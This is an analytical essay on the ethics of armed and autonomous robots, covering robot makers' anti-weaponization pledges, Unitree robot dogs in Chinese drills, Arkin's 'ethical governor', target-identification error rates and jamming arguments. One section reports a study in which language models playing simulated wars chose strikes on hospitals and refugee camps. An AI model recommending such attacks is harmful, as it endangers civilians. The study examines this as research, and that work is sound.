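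Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) show how such a contract works. Spot is a four-legged robot for industrial inspection. The terms prohibit deliberately using it to hurt or frighten people or animals, turning it into a weapon, or using it to help another weapon work. They make no exceptions, even for armies or war. But the clause's penalty for a violation is loss of the warranty, which is also the penalty for opening the robot up. An army with its own mechanics might not mind that much. According to Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal*, the company can also take stronger measures, such as stopping software updates, terminating licences and taking legal action. All of these depend on the company finding out about the violation, and a court case would be slow compared with a war. The developers of AI models set similar terms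 of use, and Anthropic has been in dispute with the US government over its terms.

Trained behaviour is the closest real equivalent to Asimov's laws. Engineers can train a walking robot to keep its distance from people, or a language model to refuse to help with an attack. The training leaves a tendency in the software rather than a readable rule, so it may fail in situations the engineers did not foresee. It is also hard to confirm that someone has removed the tendency. An outsider would have to test the robot, and even a hundred passed tests would not prove that it would behave the same way in the next situation. Retraining may also unintentionally change other behaviour.

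A military directive is easier to read but easier to replace. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry, for example, reportedly bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but it could drop the ban with an order. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons after an order from President Trump. Governments have debated a treaty on such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without adopting one. A treaty would be the hardest of these constraints to create, but it would make an open change of policy the most visible, since a state that wanted to leave would have to tell the others.

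### The open letter of October 2022

The best-known constraint in the robot industry is a public pledge, the open letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which six companies published in October 2022. Boston Dynamics led the effort. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics (which hosts the letter on its website), Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids.

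The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes such robots possible, and not to support others in doing so. They said they would review customers' intended applications "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. Their main reasons were that armed robots that anyone can buy, and that can get into places where people live and work, create new risks of harm and would damage the public trust the companies need to sell robots.

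The letter responded more to hobbyists than to armies. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reported that Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, complained of "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm commercial robots. He asked for policy to stop "bad actors". The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

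This exemption is ambiguous. It could cover only the weapons that states already had in 2022, such as missiles and armed drones, in which case it does not permit anyone to arm a robot dog. Or it could mean that the signatories would not object if a government did so. The narrow reading fits better, because the promise itself makes no exception for governments. Both readings allow unarmed military work. The Verge's *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* (2022) pointed out that robots could still do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers, and that the French military had already tried Spot for reconnaissance. The promise contains no exception for war or emergencies, but it also names no inspector and sets no penalty.

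Companies that did not sign can go on as before. One of them is Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs that sells mainly to the military and other government agencies. Arms manufacturers have mounted guns on its robots. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that because the company sells to the military, "we don't know what they do with them". Helena gives almost exactly the same answer in *R.U.R.* Foundation goes further and markets its humanoid for military work. In May 2026 it released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar, and The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* adds that weapon-related testing is reportedly taking place in Ukraine.

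Foundation's promise that a person makes the final decision to use force also seems likely to loosen. Pathak told the business newspaper that people should remain responsible for lethal decisions, but acknowledged that autonomous responses might sometimes be necessary. His example, reported in The Spokesman-Review, is a robot that has less than a minute to act and could save lives. That is a threshold constraint, and it leaves open who would decide that there was no time to ask a person.

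### How Boston Dynamics has applied its pledge

Boston Dynamics has had to decide what counts as a weapon. Semafor's *Worker backlash over ‘flash bang’ grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* describes a planned sale of Spot robots to a firm that equips police departments. The robots would have carried flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. According to a former employee, the company's ethics committee at first approved the deal, partly because it might make some situations safer for the police. Employees objected at a company-wide meeting, and Boston Dynamics soon withdrew. A spokesperson said the sale had risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

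The company said that its terms for this sale barred using the robots to control protests and allowed them only in situations involving armed or barricaded suspects or hostages. The employees doubted that the company could control when the police used the robots, which is the usual weakness of a conditional constraint that the seller sets and the buyer applies. The case also shows how much a pledge depends on who interprets it. The company first judged the sale compatible with its pledge and soon afterwards judged it incompatible, and no outsider had a say in either decision.

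Staff were less successful later in 2026, when about 300 of them signed a petition against a sale to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The contract, worth about $1.3 million, covers four modified Spots with cameras and sensors for inspecting tunnels and other dangerous places. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reports that management stood by the deal and pointed to its terms, which forbid customers to weaponize the robots or use them to harm or intimidate people. In August the company had also cited the 2022 letter, in a statement published in WHDH's *ICE purchasing Boston Dynamics robots to support operations* (2026). These robots are unarmed, so the sale doesn't break the pledge. The employees objected to the customer, and the pledge doesn't restrict which customers the company can sell to.

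### Armed robots of Unitree's make

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during Golden Dragon, a joint exercise between China and Cambodia. CNN (2024) reported that a remote operator controlled the robot as it led an infantry unit into a simulated building. Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* identifies the robot in such footage as a modified B1 made by Unitree, which had signed the letter less than two years before the exercise.

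The research company Kharon found a Chinese military video, apparently from April 2025, in which a robot dog with a rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target. A close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2 model. In July 2025, a college in Chongqing published pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree dogs, one of which launched a rocket across an athletic field. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of another Unitree model, the AS2-W, appeared in joint military drills in the weeks before August 2026.

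A widely shared video of Unitree humanoids at shooting practice was an AI-generated fake, according to a fact check by the German broadcaster DW. The robot dogs are better documented, because much of the footage comes from Chinese state media and several organisations have examined it. But the videos show exercises and demonstrations, and analysts who spoke to Kharon doubted that robot dogs would be very useful in battle yet.

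It is less clear that Unitree broke its promise. The company says its robots are for civilian use and has denied supplying the Chinese army (ThePrint, 2024, citing the Financial Times). No outsider has established how the army obtained the robots, but the army would not have needed Unitree's help. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and the Go2 starts at about $1,600, so a buyer could easily pass some on. US Marines armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in a test in November 2023, very probably without Unitree's help.

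Unitree looks weakest on its promise to review customers' plans. Kharon examined procurement records and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that its purchase was for applications in "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen the documents, and its promise applies only "when possible". But a company that was carefully reviewing its customers' plans would have had good reason to ask a university known for weapons research what it wanted the robot for.

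Outsiders may never learn whether it asked, because in 2025 China introduced rules that restrict what anyone may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about how the army uses its robots, it could not legally disclose it. The US government added Unitree to a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026 and banned imports of its future robot models the following month. These measures may reduce Unitree's American sales, but they do not affect the robots that the Chinese army already has.

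## The argument that robot soldiers save lives

People who want to arm robots often argue that doing so would save lives. Some mean the lives of their own soldiers, who could stay under cover while a robot goes forward. Others mean civilians, whom a robot without fear or anger might treat better than exhausted soldiers do. These claims need separate arguments, because a weapon can protect the army that uses it while making everyone else less safe.

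### Unnecessary risk

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument about an army's own soldiers in a 2010 paper on remotely piloted aircraft. It rests on a principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). In outline, the argument is:

1. Anyone who orders a person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a risk of death that does nothing to achieve it.
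2. A remotely piloted aircraft protects its pilot without making it harder for the pilot to act justly.
3. So a commander with a just goal has a duty to use such aircraft.

Strawser limits the first premise to cases where the safer method does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, and where other things are equal. With those conditions, the premise is hard to deny. For example, a fire brigade that owned a robot for finding gas cylinders in burning buildings would be wrong to send in a firefighter instead for the sake of tradition.

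The goal also has to be good. According to an essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016), the duty to keep soldiers out of danger seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. A commander who invades a neighbour with robots spares his own troops, but he ought to have called off the invasion. In practice, both sides in a war usually believe their goal is good, so both would conclude that they had a duty to buy robots.

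Mike LeBlanc of Foundation, who served in the US Marines for 14 years and went on more than 300 combat missions, told TIME that there is a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers. According to the version in The Independent (Uganda), he argues that robots would avoid trauma and the war crimes that stress can cause. His claim goes further than Strawser's, because a humanoid has to replace an infantryman, while a remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot. If the humanoid does the job worse, sending a soldier helps achieve the goal, and Strawser's principle allows it. Foundation's Phantom has trouble staying upright and is a long way from doing the job as well as a soldier.

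The best evidence for LeBlanc's view comes from Ukraine's supply and evacuation robots, which save soldiers without carrying weapons. A rule against harming people does not stop a robot from carrying a stretcher, so the lives saved this way are no reason to lift the rule. The case for arming robots must depend on the smaller number of tasks that require shooting, such as holding a trench. For many of these, a remote-controlled gun robot already keeps the soldier out of danger. Strawser's principle supports letting the robot choose its own targets only where remote control fails, such as when it is jammed, and only if the robot's choices are good enough.

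### Whether war would become easier to start

A government that loses fewer soldiers may fight more wars. Jennifer Kavanagh, the director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war". The magazine gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a US Navy ship to break the blockade would put a whole crew at risk. Sending an uncrewed submersible would seem less confrontational, and so would sinking that submersible. Each government might therefore take a step it would otherwise have avoided, and a larger war could follow.

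Suppose a government fights one war in a decade, losing 1,000 soldiers and killing 5,000 people. With robots, it loses only 100 soldiers per war but fights three wars in a decade. A minister who counted only the country's own dead would call this a success, because its losses fall to 300, but the number of people it kills rises to 15,000.

There is some evidence that governments behave this way. Olsthoorn agrees with critics who say that armed drones allow attacks that governments would not carry out with crewed aircraft, such as targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. A drone may well kill fewer civilians than a crewed bomber would on the same mission, but it kills more than if nobody had attacked.

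LeBlanc answers that large robot armies would deter each other. Another reply is that the objection would also count against body armour and field surgery, which reduce losses for the side that has them, yet nobody thinks a government should withhold them to keep voters reluctant to fight. This reply works well for soldiers already at war, but less well for a government deciding in peacetime whether to buy 10,000 robots, because armour only reduces losses, while robots might almost eliminate them.

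Wars that put fewer soldiers at risk can also do good, because a government might stop a massacre in which it would otherwise not have intervened. Parliaments could try to keep this benefit and limit the danger by requiring a vote before robots go abroad, as some already do for troops. But members of parliament are cautious about sending troops largely because soldiers may die, so they would probably be less cautious about sending robots. Strawser's principle does not help much here, because it concerns a single order. Each order to send a robot instead of a soldier could be right even if building a robot army leads to wars that should not have happened.

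### Moving the danger to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term "risk transfer" for Western armies' practice of protecting their own troops by fighting in ways that put local people in more danger. Olsthoorn discusses NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody in combat. The military ethicist Martin Cook commented that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, which would have put their crews in more danger.

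The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some danger to protect civilians. Traditional just war theory permits civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate to the military advantage. Walzer thinks this standard is too easy to meet. He also requires soldiers to actively try to reduce the harm to civilians, even when this increases the risk to themselves, within limits.

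Suppose six soldiers have to clear a cellar that may contain fighters, a family or both. If they go in, the expected deaths are 0.6 soldiers and 0.1 civilians. If a gun robot stands at the door and its operator fires at whatever moves, no soldiers die, but expected civilian deaths rise to 0.4. The total falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so someone who only counted lives would send the robot. Walzer would not, because it would protect soldiers by quadrupling the expected civilian deaths. Strawser need not send it either, because his principle rules out safer methods that violate the demands of justice.

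But the operator could drive the robot into the cellar and hold fire until the situation was clear, even if somebody shot the robot first. Then no soldiers might die, and the robot might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would have. Olsthoorn makes a similar point about drones, which can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and send back detailed images. He argues that refusing to use them just to prove soldiers' courage could put both soldiers and local people in more danger. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will.

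These replies answer the objection in principle, but whether they hold in a real war depends on the army's orders. An army with a robot can wait for a better view, but a commander who is short of time or robots may prefer to shoot from the door. The robot's operators are also lawful targets, so if they work from a house in a town, an enemy who attacks them endangers the neighbours.

### Killing without facing danger

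The American legal scholar Paul Kahn made a more radical argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), that US military policy was pushing against the limits of the traditional moral justification for combat. An ordinary enemy soldier, who may be a conscript, has usually done nothing to deserve death. In Kahn's view, killing him is permissible because each side imposes a risk of death on the other. If one side faces no risk, that justification disappears and the fighting becomes a kind of policing, which needs different rules about when to shoot and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

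The paradox is that an army should protect its soldiers, but protecting them better weakens its right to kill. Kahn later wrote, in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), that, figuratively, "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". If Kahn is right, fulfilling Strawser's duty to remove risk would take away the pilots' permission to kill.

The law of war, however, allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat. In the First World War the English writer Robert Graves decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing and had not noticed him. Walzer sympathises with soldiers who hold back like this, but the rules did not require it. Yvonne Chiu, who has studied cooperation between enemies, regards such reluctance as a category mistake, because war does not have to give combatants equal chances. But Kahn is asking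 what justifies the law, so citing the law does not refute him.

Strawser replies that drones are "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors further from their enemies, in a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). Gunners and bomber crews already kill from far away, and most people accept this as permissible. Kahn could answer that enemy guns can usually hit gunners too, and that bombing from a height the enemy cannot reach is exactly what he objects to.

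A stronger reply is that people may kill to protect others as well as themselves. A Russian soldier in a trench threatens many Ukrainians even if the only thing in front of him is a robot, so it doesn't matter much whether the robot's operator is in danger. This argument works for Ukraine and most countries defending themselves, but not for a powerful state that sends robots against people who cannot hurt it or anyone it is protecting. Kahn's demand for police rules seems right in that case.

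Drone attacks may also have practical drawbacks. Olsthoorn cites journalists who found that people in parts of Pakistan saw the attacks as cowardly, and a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that each attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had good reason to exaggerate, but if he was even partly right, attacks that were safe for the pilots put other people at risk later.

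### Arkin's argument about civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that robots could treat civilians better than soldiers do. He does not expect them to be perfect. His article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* compares them with real troops, and the argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers in combat often break the rules that protect civilians.
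2. They do so largely because of fear, anger, stress and the desire for revenge.
3. A robot need not have any of these.
4. Engineers will be able to build robots that identify targets and apply the law at least as well as soldiers.

If all four are true, replacing soldiers with such robots should reduce the number of civilians who die.

For the first premise, Arkin relies mainly on an anonymous US military survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, conducted between late August and early October 2006. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines said that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. These numbers match those in Wood's *Defense Department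 Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007), an account by the military's press service.

The survey is good evidence that many soldiers held alarming views, but it provides little evidence about killing. It defined mistreatment as stealing from noncombatants, damaging their property without need, or hitting or kicking them. A robot that never did any of these things could still shoot the wrong person. Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. Her statement was too reassuring, since 10 percent had reported mistreating people or property, and some of the others may have kept quiet.

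The same survey partly supports the second premise. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported a similar difference between soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems and those who did not. But soldiers in the worst fighting probably had both more anger and more encounters with civilians that could go wrong, so anger may explain only part of the difference.

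The third premise is the most appealing. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a spade may shoot rather than risk being killed. A robot can wait, and if the man has a rifle, the army loses only a machine. Arkin also mentions the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks this happened partly because people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, and he thinks robots need not do this.

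The benefit of waiting does not require autonomy, though, because the operator of a remotely controlled robot is not in the line of fire either. When three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot in January 2026, nobody nearby had to decide in a hurry whether they were hiding grenades. Arkin worries that distance makes operators numb to killing. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied the crews of British Reaper drones, found this too simple. He suggests that the crew of a fast jet flying low over an enemy may be less emotionally involved than a drone crew.

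Some emotions also protect people. Arkin cites a wartime study of 400 American soldiers in which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions, though 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how the study's author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at such figures. If they are roughly right, an army of soldiers this reluctant to shoot would fight badly, but it would also struggle to carry out a massacre. Replacing soldiers with robots removes that reluctance along with fear and anger, and leaves only the restraint that engineers have built in.

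### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposal for that restraint is a program he calls an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. The robot may attack only while it has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need and a person has accepted responsibility. Within those limits, the program works as follows:

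1. The robot's sensors classify a possible target and attach a certainty score. If the score is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire, though it may look for a better view.
2. The program turns the available information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders. A single match blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells nearby troops to take a prisoner.
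4. It checks whether the orders oblige it to attack this kind of target. If they do not, it holds fire.
5. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the release point that would cause the least damage to others. A table shows how much damage is acceptable for a target of that importance. If no release point is acceptable, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left it holds fire.

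Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the program blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The program finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, but anyone in the taxi may die.

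The taxi shows a weakness in the last step, where the program stops at the first weapon that causes an acceptable amount of damage. The aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles, which in the simulation endangered civilians within 20 feet of the impact, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. A missile might have spared the taxi, although it had only a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb. The program did not have to evaluate the missile, but a commander would at least have had to ask whether several missiles could destroy the convoy.

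The values in the table are hypothetical, but they show how much still depends on the people who set them. The table permits high collateral damage for targets of the highest importance. If an officer rated every target at that level, the governor would hardly limit collateral damage, though its prohibitions would still apply. Changes to the rules drawn from the law of war need permission from two people, which is a sensible safeguard if the two do not simply agree with each other.

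The governor is probably most useful for rules about places, such as hospitals and the limits of a permitted zone. A robot can apply these rules consistently, whereas a tired soldier might not. But the tests assumed that the robot could identify combatants accurately, which is the hardest part of the fourth premise.

### Telling combatants from civilians

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that robots cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, and that faster computers alone will not solve the problem. A sensor may detect a human shape, and perhaps a weapon, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives engineers no description they could turn into a program. Soldiers rely on common sense about what people are doing and why.

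Arkin himself lists the problem among those that remain "daunting". He expects future robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than any soldier could. These abilities would help robots find people but would help less with deciding who they are, because radar can show that someone is behind a wall without showing whether he is fighting or hiding.

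Even a system that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 10 of them combatants, and the system flags 95 percent of combatants and only 2 percent of civilians. On average, it will flag 9.5 combatants and 19.8 civilians, so about two in three of the people flagged will be civilians. Because civilians far outnumber combatants, wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all the combatants.

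With the same error rates, the result changes a great deal with the place:

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 900 | 855 | 2 | 0.2% |

A system that is tolerable in an almost empty strip along the front could therefore be a disaster in a town. To get the civilian share in the first row down to one in ten, engineers would have to cut the error rate among civilians from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Checking everyone again with a second sensor would help a lot if the two sensors made unrelated mistakes, but the farmer's rifle would probably mislead both.

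The governor's certainty threshold is meant to deal with doubtful cases, and it would if the scores were right. In the town, a flagged person has about a 32 percent chance of being a combatant, so any sensible threshold would stop the robot from firing. But if engineers had set up the software with test data in which half the people were combatants, it would report a certainty of about 98 percent for the same person. To correct this, someone would have to know roughly what share of the people in the town were combatants, and that changes when fighters leave or refugees arrive.

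The example shows that an army cannot tell from a robot's accuracy in a test how many civilians the robot would kill in a particular place. It does not show that robots are worse than people, because a soldier with the same error rates would also be wrong about two in three of the people he suspected. A soldier can at least talk to a suspect, or notice that he has been suspicious of everyone all day. A robot could do some of this too, if its makers and commanders gave it the time.

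### Language models in a simulated war

The fourth premise requires a machine to identify people correctly and to follow the law once it has the facts. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested something close to the second requirement with language models, which are AI systems that produce text. He was studying software that helps commanders plan, so none of the models steered a robot.

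Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six unnamed countries in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each conflict was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets, including a refugee camp and a hospital.

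LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in about two thirds of its simulation runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively. These choices were rare, since each run allowed about 250 actions (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), but even one strike on a hospital is unacceptable. Drinkall found a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, so the other differences between models are less certain.

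He also gave each strike on a civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model whose recommendations seemed careful at the start of a crisis might recommend more harmful attacks later.

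These results count against relying on an ordinary language model's training to make it obey the law of war. The menu described the targets in words, so the models did not have to work out from a blurred image whether a building was a hospital. But none of them had an ethical governor, and a simple list of forbidden targets would have blocked every civilian strike, so the experiment does little to undermine Arkin's design.

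Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The companies have since replaced all three models, and an army might retrain a model before using it. More importantly for Arkin's claim, no officers played the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen fewer civilian targets. This kind of simulation also can't show how many people would die in a real war. The casualty values depend only on the type of target, so a strike on a railway station has the same value at midnight as at rush hour.

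### Comparing robots and soldiers in a real war

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, apparently after its software chose the target. The attack shows that such weapons can kill the wrong people, but not that they do so more often than soldiers, whose shells and bombs also kill civilians. To compare them, a researcher would need to know how many attacks robots and soldiers each made in similar places, and how many civilians each killed. Ukraine's monthly totals of robot missions cannot be used for this because they leave out attacks.

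Even good records could mislead. Armies might send robots mainly to places that civilians have left, which would make the robots seem safer than the infantry who fight in towns. Or armies might send robots to the most dangerous buildings, where soldiers would also have killed more civilians.

Robot soldiers should also be compared with remotely controlled weapons. Arkin compares his robot with a frightened soldier under fire, and it may well do better than that soldier one day. But an army that can build such a robot can usually also put an operator in a shelter with a camera and a trigger. This operator has no reason to fear for his life at that moment and can recognise a surrender or a funeral. To justify letting robots choose whom to kill, Arkin would have to show that they do better than the operator.

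## The arguments from necessity and from the enemy's robots

Remote control can keep soldiers out of danger while a person still chooses every target. But the enemy may jam the radio link, the army may have too few people to operate its robots, or it may face robots that need no operators. Officials and manufacturers use these problems to argue that an army at war has to let machines choose whom to kill, even if a person would choose better.

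### What necessity means in law

Necessity has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech, where calling something necessary can suggest that the usual rules no longer apply. The ICRC's *Military necessity* defines the principle as permitting measures that are actually needed for a legitimate military purpose and that the law does not otherwise prohibit. The only legitimate purpose is to weaken the enemy's military capacity. An army therefore cannot use necessity to excuse something unlawful. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected that excuse in 1948, when it tried German generals whose troops had executed hostages.

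Some rules contain an exception for necessity. *The Principles of Humanity and Necessity* (ICRC, 2023) gives the example of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which let an army seize or destroy enemy property if the war imperatively demands it. The rule protecting hospitals has no such exception, although a hospital can lose its protection in narrowly defined circumstances. Hayashi argues in *Requirements of Military Necessity in International Humanitarian Law and International Criminal Law* (2010) that an army can invoke necessity only where the law expressly provides an exception in advance. Even then, the army must need the measure for a specific military purpose, and both the purpose and the measure must otherwise be lawful.

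An army short of soldiers might want to put rifles on 500 walking robots that it bought to carry supplies. The manufacturer's pledge against arming them is not part of the law of war, so the army can override it without pleading necessity, though the manufacturer might sue. But if the robots cannot recognise surrender, necessity does not permit them to shoot people who are surrendering, even if the army is losing. The legal concept of necessity is therefore of little use to someone who wants to relax the rules for robots.

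### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency is a moral exception that permits more than the law does. It applies when a danger is both imminent and of the gravest kind. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, which deliberately targeted civilians. He argues, with some hesitation, that the threat of a Nazi victory justified it.

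*Even Dirtier Hands in War* spells out the conditions more fully. The country must be the victim of aggression and about to lose the war, and defeat must be catastrophic, bringing extreme and widespread violations of human rights. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exception as tightly limited. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects any such exception.

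Ukraine is the obvious case for testing the argument from necessity. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It calls replacing soldiers with machines an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces, because Russia has far more soldiers. Ukraine is the victim of aggression, and Ukrainians have good reason to fear what would follow a defeat, so the danger may well be grave enough.

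A shortage of soldiers does not by itself make the danger imminent, though. It can last for years, which gives a government time to recruit and train people and buy remotely controlled robots. The war had tilted in Ukraine's favour by July 2026, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). The shortage could still become an emergency if the front collapsed. It would then be too late to develop autonomous robots, so an army that wanted them for such an emergency would have to build them beforehand. Walzer's exception could therefore cover only their use, not their development.

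The exception also fits the problem poorly, because Walzer uses it to excuse attacks on civilians, and a robot that lawfully shoots enemy soldiers needs no excuse. Only someone who expected the robots to break the rules protecting civilians would need to plead a supreme emergency, and few people who want to buy or sell robots would admit that they expect this.

A shortage of people does support some automation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a later paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Remote control moves these people away from the front, but the strike still needs them. Software that flew the drone and monitored the sensors would free most of them, and the commander could still decide whether to strike.

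### Jamming and the decision to fire

The technical argument is that the enemy can jam the radio link between a robot and its operator. A remotely controlled robot is useless without that link, so if it is to keep fighting, its own software has to decide when to fire. Bondar and Mande call the link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Michael Horowitz, an expert on autonomy quoted by War on the Rocks, thinks the war in Ukraine has shown the "necessity" of AI-enabled weapons where the enemy can easily disrupt remote control.

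Jamming is a serious problem. CSIS's study of Ukraine found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The interviewees included people who make these systems, so the figures may be optimistic, but even half the improvement would matter a great deal.

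However, these figures concern navigation, including the final approach to a target, and a drone can provide most of this benefit without choosing what to attack. Many Ukrainian drones can already lock on to a target that an operator has marked, a function that El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo cuando Rusia* calls "target lock". A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mex said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that he could not have hit a particular tank without such guidance, though a person had chosen the tank as the target.

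Target lock does not help if the link fails before the operator has found a target. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, expects jamming eventually to cover all of Russia and Ukraine. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he describes telling a drone to fly in some direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. That drone would be an autonomous weapon. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side's troops. The jamming argument is strongest for these long flights, but nobody can correct the drone's mistakes during them.

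Better links weaken the premise that the enemy can cut the robot off from its operator. A fibre-optic cable carries the operator's commands as light instead of radio, so radio jamming does not affect it. According to Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next-level fibre-optic drones which avoid electronic jamming*, a 1.5-kilogram reel gives a drone 10 kilometres of range, and some drones fly more than 20 kilometres past the enemy's lines. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres.

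Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter's *Fibre optic drones in Ukraine* notes, however, that cables limit a drone's range and add weight. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian unit is developing a ground platform to launch drones on such cables, which are immune to jamming but can break. A ground robot would also have to pull its cable through mud and wreckage, where shells and vehicles could cut it. A cable is no use for a flight of several hundred kilometres, but for an armed robot guarding a trench a few kilometres from its operator, it removes much of the reason for letting the robot choose its own targets.

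The premise that a robot without a link is useless is also weaker for ground robots than for aircraft. A drone that loses its link may crash, while a ground robot can stop, hold its fire and perhaps find its own way back. The drawback is that enemy soldiers could jam a robot guarding a position and walk past it. But if a robot starts choosing its own targets whenever the link fails, the enemy can decide when human control ends, and could jam the robot just as a group of refugees came down the road.

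### A game with the enemy

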